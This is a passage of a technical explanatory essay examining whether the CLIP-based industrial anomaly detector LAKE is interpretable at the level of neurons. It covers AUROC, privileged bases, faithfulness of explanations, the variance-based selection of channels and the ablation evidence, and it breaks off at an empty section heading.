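# Do individual neurons explain why a neural network flags an anomaly?

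## Anomaly detectors, neurons and faithful explanations

Anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether an input departs from what is normal. Banks use it to find suspicious card payments, network operators to find intrusions, and manufacturers to find damaged products. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Much of the field consists of ways to make that definition precise enough for a computer to use.

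Many current detectors take their measurements from inside a neural network, a program made of many small numerical units called neurons. Some researchers compute the alarm from selected neurons and say that this makes the alarm interpretable without a separate explanation method. For instance, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation*, claim "intrinsic, neuron-level interpretability" for LAKE, their industrial defect detector. This phrase can mean several things, which need different evidence.

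### From normal examples to an alarm

An anomaly detector might look for faults in photographs of glass bottles on a conveyor belt. The standard test collection for this work is MVTec AD, which according to *Multi-AD* (2026) holds 5,354 images of 15 kinds of product and material, with 73 types of defect. For bottles, *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 209 training images and 83 test images, 63 of which show faulty bottles. All the training images show good bottles, which is typical because labelled faults are scarce and, as Ruff and colleagues point out, the few that exist seldom cover every kind of fault.

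So the detector has to work from normal examples alone. It converts each training photograph into a list of numbers describing its shapes, colours and textures, and stores these lists or a summary of them. It converts each new photograph in the same way and scores it, for example by the distance from its list to the nearest stored one. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, where good bottles are stopped, but increases misses, where cracked bottles get through.

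Ruff and colleagues formally define the anomalies as the set A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}, where p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal data at the point x and τ is the threshold. Almost nobody knows p⁺ for real photographs, so detectors use the score instead and treat a large distance as a low density.

An alarm therefore means that the photograph is unlike the training photographs. The bottle may be broken, but the lamp may also have aged. MVTec AD 2, a newer dataset, includes at least four lighting conditions for every scene. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that an established detector, MSFlow, scored 51.1% lower at outlining defects when the test images had mixed lighting.

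Out-of-distribution detection, which is closely related to anomaly detection, identifies inputs of a kind that the network's training data did not contain. It is usually applied to a classifier, a network trained to sort images into a fixed set of classes, which should reject an image that belongs to none of them. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), anomaly detection treats normal data as one whole, while an out-of-distribution detector must reject unfamiliar inputs without disrupting the classification of known classes. The training data differ accordingly. Anomaly detectors typically train on normal samples only, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes, while out-of-distribution detection involves labelled categories.

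Yang and colleagues would class a chipped bottle as a sensory anomaly, because it is still a bottle and only its appearance is unusual. A tin can on the bottle line would be a semantic anomaly, because it is a different kind of object. The two fields have become harder to distinguish since the release of CLIP, a network trained on a very large number of images and their captions. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that with CLIP, researchers count an image as out-of-distribution when it fits none of the class names a user has supplied, whatever CLIP's training data contained. If the user listed only dog breeds, an image of a zebra would be out-of-distribution even if the training data included many zebras.

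### Grading a detector with AUROC

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

Suppose three good bottles score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two faulty ones score 0.5 and 0.9. This gives six pairs of one faulty and one good bottle. The faulty bottle at 0.9 scores higher than all three good ones, and the faulty bottle at 0.5 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is about 83%.

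The name comes from a second way to calculate the same number. This method lowers the threshold gradually from the top and plots the share of faulty bottles caught against the share of good bottles stopped by mistake. The detector catches half of the faulty bottles before it stops any good ones, and it catches the other half only after it has stopped a third of the good ones. The area under the resulting stepped curve is ½ × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔, which is again five sixths.

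AUROC suits anomaly detection better than plain accuracy, which *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) calls unsuitable because anomalies are so rare. If one bottle in a hundred is faulty, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, but its AUROC is 50%. Papers on images often report both image-level AUROC, for whether the picture contains a fault, and pixel-level AUROC, for whether the detector marks the right spots.

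But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Two detectors that rank the five bottles as above both get 83%, even if one does so because of cracks in the glass and the other because someone photographed most of the faulty bottles on a darker afternoon.

### Neurons, channels and the residual stream

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. For a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function here is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer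 has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0. Functions like ReLU, which do more than scale and add, are called nonlinearities.

Networks for images repeat such calculations across the picture, producing a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for every position or patch. A channel is one coordinate of that vector, such as the fortieth number at every patch. In convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter over the whole image, some researchers use "neuron" for a filter with its entire map of outputs, while others call the map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, as Feucht and Bau note. The "neurons" that Li and colleagues select for LAKE are channels of patch features.

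The choice of word matters most in transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image models. A transformer maintains a running sum for each word or image patch, the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the attention block, which moves information between positions, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the MLP, which processes each position separately. Inside the MLP sit neurons in the strict sense, each with its own nonlinearity. A coordinate of the stream has none. It is a subtotal.

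*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows why this makes a coordinate less likely to be a meaningful unit. We can rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the matrices that write to the stream and read from it to match. The model then behaves as before, even though every coordinate holds a different number. If coordinate 40 had a meaning, the rotation has spread it over hundreds of coordinates.

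The trick fails where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by a quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on which axes the function acts along. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way are called a privileged basis.

For this reason, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis. They add that having such a basis is only a minimal condition for asking what a neuron means, since many neurons in one are still polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things.

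An experiment supports the distinction. Arora and colleagues searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that could perform one grammatical task, matching a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). The sets of neurons inside the MLPs were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLPs' outputs, the vectors that are added to the running sum. The researchers hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

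In trained models, however, the coordinates of the stream are not interchangeable. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model of 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. Models that they trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed essentially as well, so these special coordinates seem to be a side effect. They tentatively attributed them to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such rescaling. The outlying coordinates appeared only with Adam. Because the training algorithm can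 produce extreme values in a coordinate, their size alone is poor evidence that the coordinate represents anything.

### What counts as an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which describe what actually produced the output. Writers on explanation often conflate the two. To show the danger, they describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. The judge would be less misled, and perhaps better off, with no explanation.

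Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasons. Similarly, a heat map that highlights the crack in a bottle shows what an inspector hopes to see, but the model may have raised the alarm for another reason.

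Explanations can also be intrinsic, meaning they are read off the computation that makes the decision, or post-hoc, meaning another method produces them afterwards. Among the detectors that Yuan and Wu survey, FCDD counts as intrinsic because it generates a map of abnormality over the image, and training pushes the sum of the map up for abnormal images and down for normal ones. GEE is post-hoc because it first computes a score and then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each input feature, to identify which features mattered.

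An intrinsic explanation doesn't rely on a second model to explain the decision, which is some reason to expect it to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is still a claim to verify by the same tests as any other explanation. They cite attention weights, which many researchers took to be readable reasons until later experiments cast doubt on them. One such test is erasure, which involves removing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checking that the decision changes, or removing the unimportant parts and checking that it doesn't. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, since nearly any method will fail on some input.

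Researchers apply the same idea to neurons through ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero, its average or another value to see what changes. Arora and colleagues replaced the activation of every unit outside a chosen group with its average and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. On their scale, 1 means the full preference remained and 0 means no more remained than with every unit ablated. They call this number faithfulness too, but it is an average over many sentences, so a group that scores near 1 could still be the wrong explanation for a particular sentence.

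Even a perfectly faithful explanation can reveal that a detector flagged something for a bad reason. Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen (2023), in *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection*, distinguish what the user wants caught, what the detector catches and what the explanation gives as the cause. In their example of credit-card fraud, the bank wants to catch people obtaining money or goods by unethical means, the detector catches unusually large payments and payments in new places, and the explanation gives the payment's taking place at midnight as the cause. A faithful explanation would match what the detector catches, but the detector would still be catching unusual payments rather than fraud itself.

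### Four claims under one phrase

When someone says that a detector is interpretable at the level of neurons, they may be claiming any of the following.

- Sufficiency: these neurons suffice for good detection. The evidence is an AUROC, measured over many images with a detector that uses only these neurons.
- Origin: this alarm came from these neurons. The evidence is a breakdown of one image's score that shows how much each neuron added.
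- Control: changing these neurons would change the decision. The evidence is an ablation on the image in question.
- Meaning: each neuron has a meaning that a person can state. The evidence is a description that correctly predicts when the neuron will be active, on images that played no part in writing it.

When an alarm has more than one sufficient cause, a neuron can be part of its origin without controlling it. For example, if two neurons each push a score past the threshold on their own, the alarm came from both, but resetting either one leaves it in place.

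Sufficiency can hold while the other three fail. Suppose the bottle detector adds up the squared distance from normal in each of 1,000 channels of a residual stream. Good bottles score less than 20, so the threshold is 20. The channels record much of the same information, and an engineer finds that 50 of them, with a threshold of 1, separate good bottles from faulty ones almost as well as all 1,000 do. Those 50 are therefore sufficient. Now the full detector flags a bottle with a chipped rim at a score of 100, of which the 50 channels contributed 2.5 and the other 950 contributed the rest. Resetting the 50 to their normal averages lowers the score only to 97.5, so the detector still rejects the bottle. Suppose also that each of the 50 mixes traces of glare, curvature, background and much else, so no inspector can say what any of them represents.

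If the engineer discarded the other 950 channels, as detectors built on selected neurons roughly do, the score would come entirely from the remaining 50. But that would be true of every alarm, so it wouldn't tell the inspector what was different about this bottle. Splitting the score by channel might not tell them either. If each of the 50 channels added 0.05 to the total of 2.5, resetting any one would leave 2.45, well over the threshold of 1, and the inspector would have a list of 50 equally small contributions from unnamed channels.

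## How LAKE selects neurons and scores an image for defects

LAKE is roughly the kind of detector the engineer built. It compares new photographs with photographs of good products, using only 100 channels from inside CLIP. The name stands for latent anomaly knowledge excavation, after what Li and colleagues think those channels contain. They hypothesize that CLIP already contains the knowledge needed to recognise defects, although it was trained only on captioned images. They think this knowledge sits in a sparse set of "anomaly-sensitive" neurons that are under-activated in ordinary use. The idea comes from research that traced facts in language models to small groups of units.

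Li and colleagues object that most detectors built on CLIP treat it as a black box. Engineers attach trained adapters, tune the text prompts or store large banks of features, and the detector improves without anyone learning which part of CLIP is responsible for its performance. The researchers argue that explanation methods don't fill this gap, because most are post-hoc or consist of descriptions written by a language model. They concede that such methods may explain why a model made a particular prediction, but say the methods can't identify the units that hold the model's knowledge.

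### From a photograph to a score

LAKE keeps CLIP's weights fixed. It uses ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, a transformer that divides a 336 × 336 image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch has a feature vector with 1,024 channels, which the network updates in each of its 24 layers. *VisualAD* (2026), the paper on a rival detector, gives this layer count for the same model. Li and colleagues read the vectors at one layer, which they call l, but don't say which one it is.

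To choose the channels, they run a set of normal images through CLIP and compute the variance of each channel:

σ²(d) = average of (h(i, d) − m(d))² over all patches i of all normal images

where h(i, d) is the value of channel d at patch i, and m(d) is the average value of that channel. A channel that takes the values 1, 3, 1 and 3 at four patches has a variance of 1, and a channel that is 2 everywhere has a variance of 0. LAKE keeps the 100 channels with the highest variance.

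The average runs over patches as well as images, so a channel can score highly even if all good bottles look the same. For example, a channel whose value is 0 on the background and 10 on the glass in every photograph varies a lot within each one.

Next, LAKE stores the selected channels of every normal patch in a gallery, G. With 64 normal images of 576 patches each, the gallery holds 36,864 vectors of 100 numbers. Dropping the other channels saves about 90% of the memory.

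When a new photograph arrives, LAKE takes the same 100 channels at each patch, a vector z(i), and looks for the most similar vector in the gallery:

D(i) = minimum over g in G of ½ × (1 − z(i)·g / (|z(i)| |g|))

Here z(i)·g is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors channel by channel and adds up the results. |g| is the length of g. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so only their directions matter, and (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. D(i) is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. The search covers the whole gallery, so a patch from the neck of the new bottle may match a patch from the base of an old bottle.

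This distance is standard. *WinCLIP* (2023) and *AF-CLIP* (2025) both use the same formula without selecting channels. The new part of LAKE's visual score is the selection of the 100 channels.

The visual score of the whole photograph, V, is the largest D(i). Li and colleagues prefer the maximum to an average because defects are often tiny. Suppose a scratch covers 2 of the 576 patches, with a distance of 0.4 at those two and 0.05 everywhere else. The average is 0.051, almost the same as for an intact bottle, while the maximum is 0.4. But a single odd patch, such as one with a speck of dust on the background, can determine the score. LAKE also enlarges the grid of distances to the size of the photograph to make a heat map of where the defect might be.

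A strong visual difference may still be harmless, for example when wood has an unusual grain. Li and colleagues therefore add a text score. They take each patch's vector from a deeper layer and compute its dot product with CLIP's encodings of two sentences, "a photo of a normal bottle" and "a photo of an anomalous bottle". If the results are n and a, the patch's probability of being anomalous is

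P(i) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eⁿ)

and the text score T is the largest P(i) in the photograph. CLIP ordinarily divides the similarities by a small constant first, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. The formula for LAKE has no such constant. If all the vectors have length 1, a gap of 0.08 between a and n gives a probability of only 0.52.

Patches and sentences may not be comparable in this way. *WinCLIP* reports that CLIP's patch features matched text poorly and produced poor maps of defects, and suggests that this is because CLIP's training never compares individual patches with captions. WinCLIP instead encodes small windows of the image with CLIP and compares each encoding with the text.

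The final score is a weighted sum:

S = (1 − α)V + αT, with α = 0.3

Li and colleagues write that reliable detection requires both a departure from normal appearance and a match with the idea of abnormality. Adding the two scores doesn't require both, since a high enough value of one can make up for a low value of the other.

### Why choose the channels that vary most?

Choosing the most variable channels goes against a common view in anomaly detection, which would favour the channels that vary least. If the brightness of good bottles varies widely but the curvature of their rims hardly varies, a small change in curvature is more suspicious than a large change in brightness.

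Li and colleagues acknowledge this view but argue that large pre-trained models are different. They say a channel that hardly changes on normal images is probably dormant or records something irrelevant to the task, while channels that vary a lot encode the product's structure. A defect that disrupts that structure should therefore show up in those channels.

Li and colleagues support the argument by comparing their selection to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. These directions are usually mixtures of many channels, but if the channels are uncorrelated, the directions are the channels themselves, and ranking channels by variance gives the same result as PCA. Li and colleagues assume that CLIP's channels are uncorrelated because its features are "highly disentangled". However, they don't report measuring the correlations, and elsewhere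 they call the activation space of such models "polysemantic". In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found that individual neurons in CLIP often correspond to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They studied neurons inside the MLPs rather than channels of patch features, but their finding doesn't support the assumption.

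Even if the comparison with PCA held, the most variable directions might not be the ones that reveal defects. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) tested this on MVTec AD in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*. They fitted a multivariate bell curve to the features of normal images in EfficientNet, an image classifier, and scored each test image by its distance from the centre, taking variances and correlations into account. With all 272 channels of one layer, the AUROC was 96.7%. When they kept only the most variable directions, it fell to 93.4% with 99% of the variance retained and to 87.1% with 95% retained. The least variable directions, which held 1% of the variance, gave 96.1% on their own. A version of the score that ignored correlations reached only 85.1%.

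Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, built a detector using only the directions that vary least. They applied PCA to patch features from DINOv2, another large vision model, removed the directions that accounted for 99% of the variance in normal patches, and scored each new patch by what remained. With one normal image per product, the detector reached an image-level AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec AD, compared with 94.7% for LAKE with 64 images. The two detectors use different networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of directions alone. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023), however, found no connection between a direction's variance and how well it separates normal from anomalous images.

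These results are compatible with LAKE detecting defects well, because choosing channels is different from choosing directions. Suppose two channels always have equal values on good bottles: (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3). Both channels vary, so LAKE might keep both. If a defect produces (3, 1), each number is within its normal range, but the vector points in a new direction, and its cosine distance from every good patch is about 0.05 instead of 0. PCA with one direction would keep only the diagonal on which the good patches lie, and projecting (3, 1) onto that diagonal gives (2, 2), a normal patch.

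LAKE can therefore detect a defect along a direction in which normal patches don't vary, as long as the channels involved vary individually. If many of its 100 channels are correlated, LAKE may work partly for the reason Li and colleagues reject.

A channel can also have a high variance for reasons unrelated to the product. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fewer than four activations in the ViT-L version of CLIP were far larger than all the others. They appear from layer 13 onwards, always in the same channels but at seemingly random patches. They function as constants that the network depends on, since setting the two largest to zero greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, while setting them to their average values hardly affected it.

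If such a channel has a value of 100 at one patch in each image and 0 at the other 575, its variance is about 17. It would rank far above an ordinary channel with a variance of 1, even though it contains no information about the bottle. Patches with unusually large feature vectors tend to lie in plain background, according to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes these patches as having lost local detail and taken on information about the whole image. The problem would not affect LAKE if it reads a layer before the thirteenth. Li and colleagues don't say which layer it reads or check whether the 100 channels include any like this.

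### What can LAKE tell an inspector about one alarm?

LAKE selects its 100 channels before it processes any test image, so the list is the same for every bottle, whether it passes or fails.

A bottle's visual score comes from a single patch, so an engineer can point to that square on the photograph. The patch's distance comes from a single gallery vector, so the engineer can also show the inspector the most similar patch on a good bottle. But neither patch shows which channels were responsible for the distance.

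A little algebra does. Scale the patch's vector and its nearest gallery vector to length 1, and call the results u and v. Then

Σ (uₖ − vₖ)² = Σ uₖ² + Σ vₖ² − 2 Σ uₖvₖ = 2 − 2u·v

where k runs over the 100 channels. Dividing by 4 gives

½(1 − u·v) = ¼ Σ (uₖ − vₖ)²

The left side is LAKE's distance. The right side splits that distance into 100 nonnegative terms, one for each channel.

For example, with three channels, the patch might be (0, 3, 4) and its nearest gallery vector (0, 1, 0). The patch has length 5, so it normalizes to u = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the gallery vector already has length 1. Their cosine is 0.6, so the distance is ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

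| Channel | u | v | Squared difference | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The third channel accounts for four fifths of the distance in one patch of one photograph. A different defect would give different shares.

Li and colleagues report no such split for any image. They base their claim of neuron-level interpretability mainly on LAKE keeping CLIP's original channels, whereas PCA would mix them and destroy their individual meanings. But they don't say what any of the 100 channels means. A detector can also use PCA and still have a score that splits by channel. SubspaceAD, for example, removes the most variable directions from a patch's vector and scores the patch by the squared length of the remainder, whose coordinates are still the original channels. If the remainder were (0, 0.2, 0.4), the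 score would be 0.2, and the three channels would contribute 0, 0.04 and 0.16.

The split of LAKE's distance is exact, but other exact splits exist. One gives each channel the share ½(vₖ² − uₖvₖ), which measures how much of the gallery patch's pattern is missing from the new patch. These shares also add up to 0.2, but in the example the second channel gets all of it and the third gets nothing. The original split has the advantage that it treats both vectors alike and never produces a negative share. Still, an inspector told that "channel 3 caused the alarm" should know that this answer depends partly on the choice of formula.

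The shares also don't predict how the distance would change if a channel changed. Setting the third channel of the patch to zero leaves (0, 3, 0), which points the same way as the gallery vector, so the distance falls from 0.2 to 0, although the channel's share was only 0.16. Setting only the second channel to zero leaves (0, 0, 4), which is at right angles to the gallery vector, so the distance rises to 0.5, although this channel also had a positive share. This happens because LAKE compares directions, so changing one channel alters the proportions of all the others. In the full detector, the change could also make a different gallery vector the nearest, or a different patch the highest-scoring.

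Splitting the score by channel could also show whether all 100 channels contribute substantially to LAKE's result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did a similar analysis of language models. They divided the cosine similarity between two words' feature vectors into the products uₖvₖ and averaged each channel's share over 500,000 random pairs. In one layer of XLNet, a single channel out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, similarities computed without the three largest contributors explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones.

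Timkey and van Schijndel then set individual channels to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The channels that dominated the similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. LAKE applies the same similarity measure to a different kind of network, and selecting channels for high variance could make it more likely that a few of them dominate. If two or three channels produced most of LAKE's alarms, they could indicate defects accurately and still matter little to how CLIP recognises anything. That would weaken the case that LAKE uncovers knowledge the model already uses.

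Even a complete split of the distance would leave out the text score, which uses whole vectors from a deeper layer and not the 100 selected channels. LAKE never compares those channels with text, so one of Li and colleagues' arguments against PCA doesn't apply. They say that mixing the visual channels would break their correspondence with the text encodings. An engineer could divide the gap between the two sentences' dot products among the coordinates of the deeper vector, but those coordinates aren't the neurons that LAKE selects.

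The text score can decide whether LAKE raises an alarm. Suppose two bottles both have a visual score of 0.15, with text scores of 0.50 and 0.52, and the threshold is 0.26. The first bottle scores 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.255 and passes, while the second scores 0.261 and sets off the alarm. LAKE's heat map uses only the visual distances, so both bottles could have the same map and the same share of the distance from each of the 100 channels. The patch with the highest text score may also not be the one that the heat map highlights.

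## What LAKE's experiments show about its neurons

Li and colleagues gave LAKE 64 photographs of good products and tested it on three industrial collections. It reached image-level AUROCs of 94.7% on MVTec AD, 89.4% on VisA and 96.2% on BTAD, the highest in their main table for each collection.

These scores show that 100 channels and two sentences of text are enough for good detection. The researchers also conclude that CLIP's knowledge of anomalies is concentrated in these channels, and that the channels represent one concept of anomaly shared by all products. Both conclusions need evidence beyond these scores.

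### How many normal images did the other detectors have?

Almost all the figures that LAKE is compared with match those in *VisualAD*, which tests zero-shot detection. A zero-shot detector is given no images of the product it will inspect, whereas LAKE is given 64 images of defect-free examples. These should make defects easier for LAKE to detect, although VisualAD had the advantage of training on labelled defects in other products, and LAKE is given no examples of defects.

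Lendering and colleagues list results for detectors that received a few normal images. The table below shows some of these alongside LAKE's results and the zero-shot results. PromptAD is another detector built on CLIP.

| Detector | Normal images | MVTec AD | VisA | BTAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | 0 | 90.4% | 75.6% | 68.2% |
| VisualAD (with CLIP) | 0 | 92.2% | 84.7% | 94.9% |
| WinCLIP | 4 | 95.2% | 87.3% | – |
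| PromptAD | 4 | 96.6% | 89.1% | – |
| SubspaceAD | 4 | 98.0% | 94.7% | – |
| LAKE | 64 | 94.7% | 89.4% | 96.2% |

With four normal images, WinCLIP and PromptAD do better than LAKE on MVTec AD and slightly worse on VisA. SubspaceAD does better than LAKE on both, although it uses a different network.

Li and colleagues also report that LAKE outscores raw CLIP by 70.5 points on BTAD. Raw CLIP scored 25.7% there, much worse than guessing, so it usually gave good products higher anomaly scores than faulty ones. Reversing those anomaly scores would have produced 74.3%.

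Another experiment adds LAKE to two existing detectors. WinCLIP's image-level AUROC on MVTec AD rises from 90.4% to 92.8%, and its pixel-level AUROC from 82.3% to 95.7%. But WinCLIP was zero-shot here, so LAKE gave it normal images as well as a selection of neurons, and either could explain the gain. The other detector, ReMP-AD, already had normal images, and its image-level AUROC rises only from 96.8% to 96.9%. Without LAKE, ReMP-AD still scores higher than LAKE's 94.7%, but the main table omits this result.

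LAKE could be interpretable without being the most accurate detector. The evidence about its neurons comes from comparing versions of LAKE with each other.

### The top 100 channels against a random 100

The most informative experiment replaces the 100 most variable channels with 100 random channels from the same layer. On MVTec AD, this lowers image-level AUROC from 94.7% to 81.6%, pixel-level AUROC from 93.7% to 78.5%, and per-region overlap (PRO) from 88.9% to 45.8%.

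PRO measures how well a heat map covers the defects. At a given threshold, it takes each separate defect, finds the share of its pixels that the detector marks, and averages these shares. Researchers then average over a range of thresholds, usually those at which the detector wrongly marks up to 30% of normal pixels. Suppose a photograph shows a crack of 1,000 pixels and a chip of 10, and the detector marks 900 pixels of the crack and none of the chip. It has marked 89% of the defective pixels, but the average of the two shares, 90% and 0%, is 45%, because the chip counts as much as the crack.

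This is good evidence that the choice of channels matters, because both versions use the same network, layer, photographs and formula. The ranking uses no images of defects, so it can't be based on which channels respond to cracks. Li and colleagues also kept the same settings, 100 channels and a text weight of 0.3, for VisA, BTAD and a set of brain scans. If information about defects were spread evenly over CLIP's channels, any 100 of them should work about equally well. Variance on normal images therefore seems useful for finding the channels that help with detection.

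It doesn't follow that the channels respond specifically to anomalies, because they may vary strongly on any image. A channel that tracks local contrast, for instance, would vary across an image of a bottle, a street or a dog. It would help to detect scratches, which change the contrast, but it would be "anomaly-sensitive" only in the sense that it responds to any change in contrast, including those caused by anomalies.

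The random channels may also be a weak baseline. If the top 100 channels hold most of the variance in CLIP's patch vectors, distances computed from them would be close to distances computed from all 1,024. A random 100 would include only about ten of the top 100 on average (100 × 100 / 1,024 ≈ 9.8), so it would lose most of the differences between patches, whether or not they related to defects. In that case, the experiment would show that the top 100 compress the whole vector well.

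The random channels still did fairly well, with a pixel-level AUROC of 78.5%. The text score did not contribute to that result, because LAKE's heat maps use only the visual distances. Either a good deal of information about defects lies outside the top 100 channels, or the ten or so channels that the random set shares with the top 100 account for much of the result. The researchers report a single result for the random version without saying how many draws it represents, so readers can't tell how much luck was involved.

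### Channels with unusually large values

Rare spikes could lift an irrelevant channel into LAKE's top 100, but a channel with large values at most positions could also distort the comparison. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* calls such channels outlier features. The two versions of Llama 2 in the study had 10 and 25 of them, and none was a channel with the rare spikes. If an outlier feature is almost constant, its low variance would keep it out of LAKE's top 100, while a random draw might include it.

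Such a channel would shrink LAKE's visual distances. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their distance is 0.5. If a third channel has the value 10 in both, they become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), with a cosine of 100/101 and a distance of about 0.005. The text score's weight stays the same as these distances shrink, so the text score could determine most of the ranking. In that case, the random version would look worse at the image level partly because its visual and text scores were on mismatched scales. This can't explain the gap at the pixel level, where LAKE uses no text.

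CLIP does have unusually large channels, at least in its output. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, examined 16 CLIP image encoders by measuring the kurtosis of their final image vectors. Kurtosis is the average of

((hₖ − μ) / s)⁴

over all channels k, where hₖ is the value of channel k, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the values in the vector. Values that follow a bell curve give about 3. A vector with 999 zeros and a single value of 100 gives almost 1,000, because the fourth power makes one extreme value count for a great deal.

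Many of the encoders had a kurtosis far above 3, with some channels several orders of magnitude above the average. The test images came from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, so these channels stand out even without an industrial defect. They may still be useful, because they appeared only in models that performed well on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, and fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced both the kurtosis and this robustness. However, the measurements used one vector for the whole image, and the patch vectors that LAKE uses may behave differently. Crabbé and colleagues also found that the robust encoders encoded many concepts in their channels, which is further evidence against the assumption that CLIP's features are disentangled.

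Some of CLIP's patches develop extremely long vectors. *Beyond Semantics* studied the version of CLIP that LAKE uses, among others, and found that whether a patch does this depends strongly on the rest of the image. The vector for a patch of plain background could therefore change because something changed elsewhere in the photograph.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes a way to control for this. In OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the researchers traced the outlying patches to particular neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to an extra position outside the image and set its activation to zero everywhere else. This moved the outliers out of the image patches, while doing the same with random neurons did not. Running LAKE on a network modified this way would show whether LAKE's ranking and accuracy depend on these outliers.

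### Why might 100 channels work best?

Li and colleagues tried different numbers of channels on MVTec AD and got the best results with 100. They say 50 channels lose important normal variation, while 150 or more add redundant patterns that dilute the signal. They take the peak to confirm that knowledge of anomalies is concentrated in a sparse set.

A peak could also occur if many more channels contained useful information. Suppose a detector adds up squared deviations from independent channels, each scaled to average 1 on normal images. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the total over K channels has a standard deviation of √(2K). Now suppose a defect raises the squared deviation by an average of 0.5 in each of the best 100 channels and 0.1 in each of the next 100.

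- With 100 channels, the defect raises the total by 50, which is 50/√200 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations.
- With 200 channels, it raises the total by 60, which is 60/√400 = 3.0 standard deviations.

Detection gets worse as channels are added because each one adds noise, even though each also responds to the defect. If the detector weighted each channel by its usefulness, all 200 together would give about 3.6 standard deviations. LAKE compares angles rather than adding squared deviations, but it also can't give less useful channels less weight. The peak may therefore show how many channels this formula can use, and many other CLIP channels may also carry information about defects.

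The choice of 100 also used labelled defects indirectly, since calculating an AUROC requires them. The 94.7% on MVTec AD is the best of several results on the same images, which probably makes it slightly too high. The results on the other collections don't have this problem. The researchers suggest that an engineer without labelled defects could choose the number by finding where the sorted variances level off, but they don't report which number that gives.

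### Do the channels represent a universal concept of anomaly?

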